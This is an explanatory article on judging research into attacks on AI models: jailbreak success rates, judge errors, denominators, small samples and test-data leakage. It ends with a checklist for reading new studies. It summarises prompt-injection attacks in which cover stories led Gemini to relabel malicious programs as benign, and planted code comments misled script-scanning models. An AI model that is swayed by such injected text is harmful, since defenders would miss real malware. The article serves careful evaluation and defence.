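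In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N, the method of repeated random changes, had the highest success rate before they corrected for such errors and the lowest afterwards. They tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so this doesn't overturn the earlier results on commercial models, but it is a reason to ask how researchers checked each success.

A judge's errors can also make one model look safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the reported rate as

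reported rate = (share of real successes caught) × *a* + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose the true success rate, *a*, is 50% for two models. If the judge correctly flags 90% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it correctly flags 76% of the successful attacks on the second model and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, the measured rate is 46%. The models are equally vulnerable, and the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases.

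Experiments on malware verdicts mostly avoid this problem, because software can check whether the model answered "malicious" or "benign". It does affect experiments in which a model has to explain a flaw in its own words, such as the study of obfuscated code by Li, Li and colleagues.

### One experiment, three percentages

A percentage also depends on what the researchers divide by. Choi and colleagues tested their cover story on 50 malicious Windows programs, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally classified 35 as malicious. With the cover story, Gemini changed 30 of those 35 verdicts to benign and one to suspicious. These results could produce three different headlines:

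| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detected programs that became "benign" | 30 ÷ 35 | 86% |
| All programs that went from "malicious" to "benign" | 30 ÷ 50 | 60% |
| All programs rated below "malicious" after the attack | (31 + 15) ÷ 50 | 92% |

Choi and colleagues use the first figure, which is reasonable for measuring the attack, because an attacker gains little from changing a verdict that was already wrong. The second is lower only because it includes the 15 programs whose verdicts were already wrong, which could not count as successes for the attack. The third is closer to what a defender needs to know, though it assumes that those 15 programs stayed below "malicious". The comparable figure before the attack was 30%.

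The choice of denominator affects the comparison between Windows and Linux. The study's 40% success rate for Linux programs is a share of all 40 files, while its 86% for Windows is a share of only some files. This makes the attack look less than half as effective on Linux. Dividing by all the files in both cases narrows the gap to 60% for Windows and 40% for Linux.

Jailbreak success rates can't be compared directly when the methods get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt.

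They then sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In a separate study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new method should clearly outperform simple repetition to count as an advance.

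The requests themselves may also be harmless. The same study used 160 supposedly prohibited requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the study's ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's rules, so a model that answers the other nine hasn't necessarily failed.

### Small samples and fixed attacks

Many of the experiments used a few dozen files, so their results are uncertain. If an attack succeeds in 30 of 35 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 71% to 94%. Gao used a different attack to reverse the HarmBench classifier's verdict in 21 of 30 cases, and reports an interval of 54% to 86%. A result of zero is also uncertain, because an attack that works on 8% of files would fail on all 35 about one time in 20.

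These intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't show whether programs from a public malware collection resemble the files that reach a particular company.

Choosing an attack and measuring it on the same files can exaggerate its success. Choi and colleagues first compared three kinds of cover story on the same 35 programs, with success rates of 40%, 51% and 83%, and built the main attack on the best one. Its lead is too large to be mostly luck, but a test on new files would have been more convincing. They also assumed that each program would behave as before because they left its executable code unchanged, but they did not run the altered programs to check.

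In another respect, the experiment may understate the danger, because the attack didn't adapt to Gemini's replies. A real attacker who could see the verdicts might do better. Adapting the attack matters even more in tests of defences, as the failure of Crawford and McClure's classifier against adapted attacks showed.

### Test code the model may have seen before

Researchers often test models on public code with known flaws, but developers also train models on public code, so a model might recognise a famous flaw from its training data instead of finding it. Evertz and colleagues simulated this by adding part of the test data to a small model's training data. Adding a fifth of the test data raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. The score kept rising almost in proportion as they added more.

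They then looked for signs of the same problem in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model the first half of 100 functions and 100 developers' notes from a public collection of flaws, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced the missing half of any of them, even approximately. This is some evidence that the models did not train on that collection, though a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Most of the leakage the team recorded in the 72 papers was likely rather than proven.

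Leakage could also distort studies of obfuscation. If a model recognises the original code from its training, renaming everything in the code may prevent that, and its score would fall partly because it can no longer rely on memory. Flaws that became public after the model's training ended are a better test.

### Security companies as sources

Security companies see attacks that university researchers can't. Cloudflare says one of its products assesses 3.5 billion scripts a day. That product uses a language model to detect malicious scripts, so Cloudflare, like the vendors discussed earlier, has a commercial interest in how people understand the threat.

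Companies' reports are most reliable on whether something happened. When a company publishes a file's fingerprint, other researchers can often find the same file and check the description. They can't check a success rate if the company withholds the models' names or the samples. Cloudflare didn't name the models it tested, so other researchers can't repeat its experiment or tell whether the one model that a few comments misled is still in use.

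Unlike many companies, Cloudflare published the limitations of its study. It acknowledges that the comments it planted may have been less subtle than real ones, and that the same models could behave differently at another provider that filters requests or replies.

Cloudflare may also claim more than its evidence supports. It recommends removing comments before a model reads a script and calls this highly effective. In its results, a few comments misled only one model, which would benefit from their removal. But another model detected far more scripts with 1,000 comments than without any, so removing the comments would remove the clue that exposed the attacker. A scanner would need to check the comments separately before discarding them.

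News coverage can add errors. Techzine's *Cloudflare attackers are deceiving AI models with prompt injection* reports that detection nearly halves when comments make up less than 1% of a file. In Cloudflare's figures, detection fell by only about a fifth, and part of that fall probably reflects file size. The share of scripts that the models missed rose by almost half, so Techzine may have confused the two figures.

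### A checklist for reading a new study

1. Which exact model version did the researchers test, when, and can anyone still use it?
2. What did they count as success, and did a partial result qualify?
3. What is each percentage a share of? The raw counts are more useful than the percentage.
4. How many attempts did the attacker have for each file or request?
5. Who or what judged the results, and did people check enough of them?
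6. Did the test include harmless files, and the same malicious files without the attack?
7. Did the attacker know about the defence and adapt to it?
8. Did the altered programs still work, and could the model have seen the originals in training?
9. Do the authors sell a remedy, and have they published enough for someone else to repeat the test?
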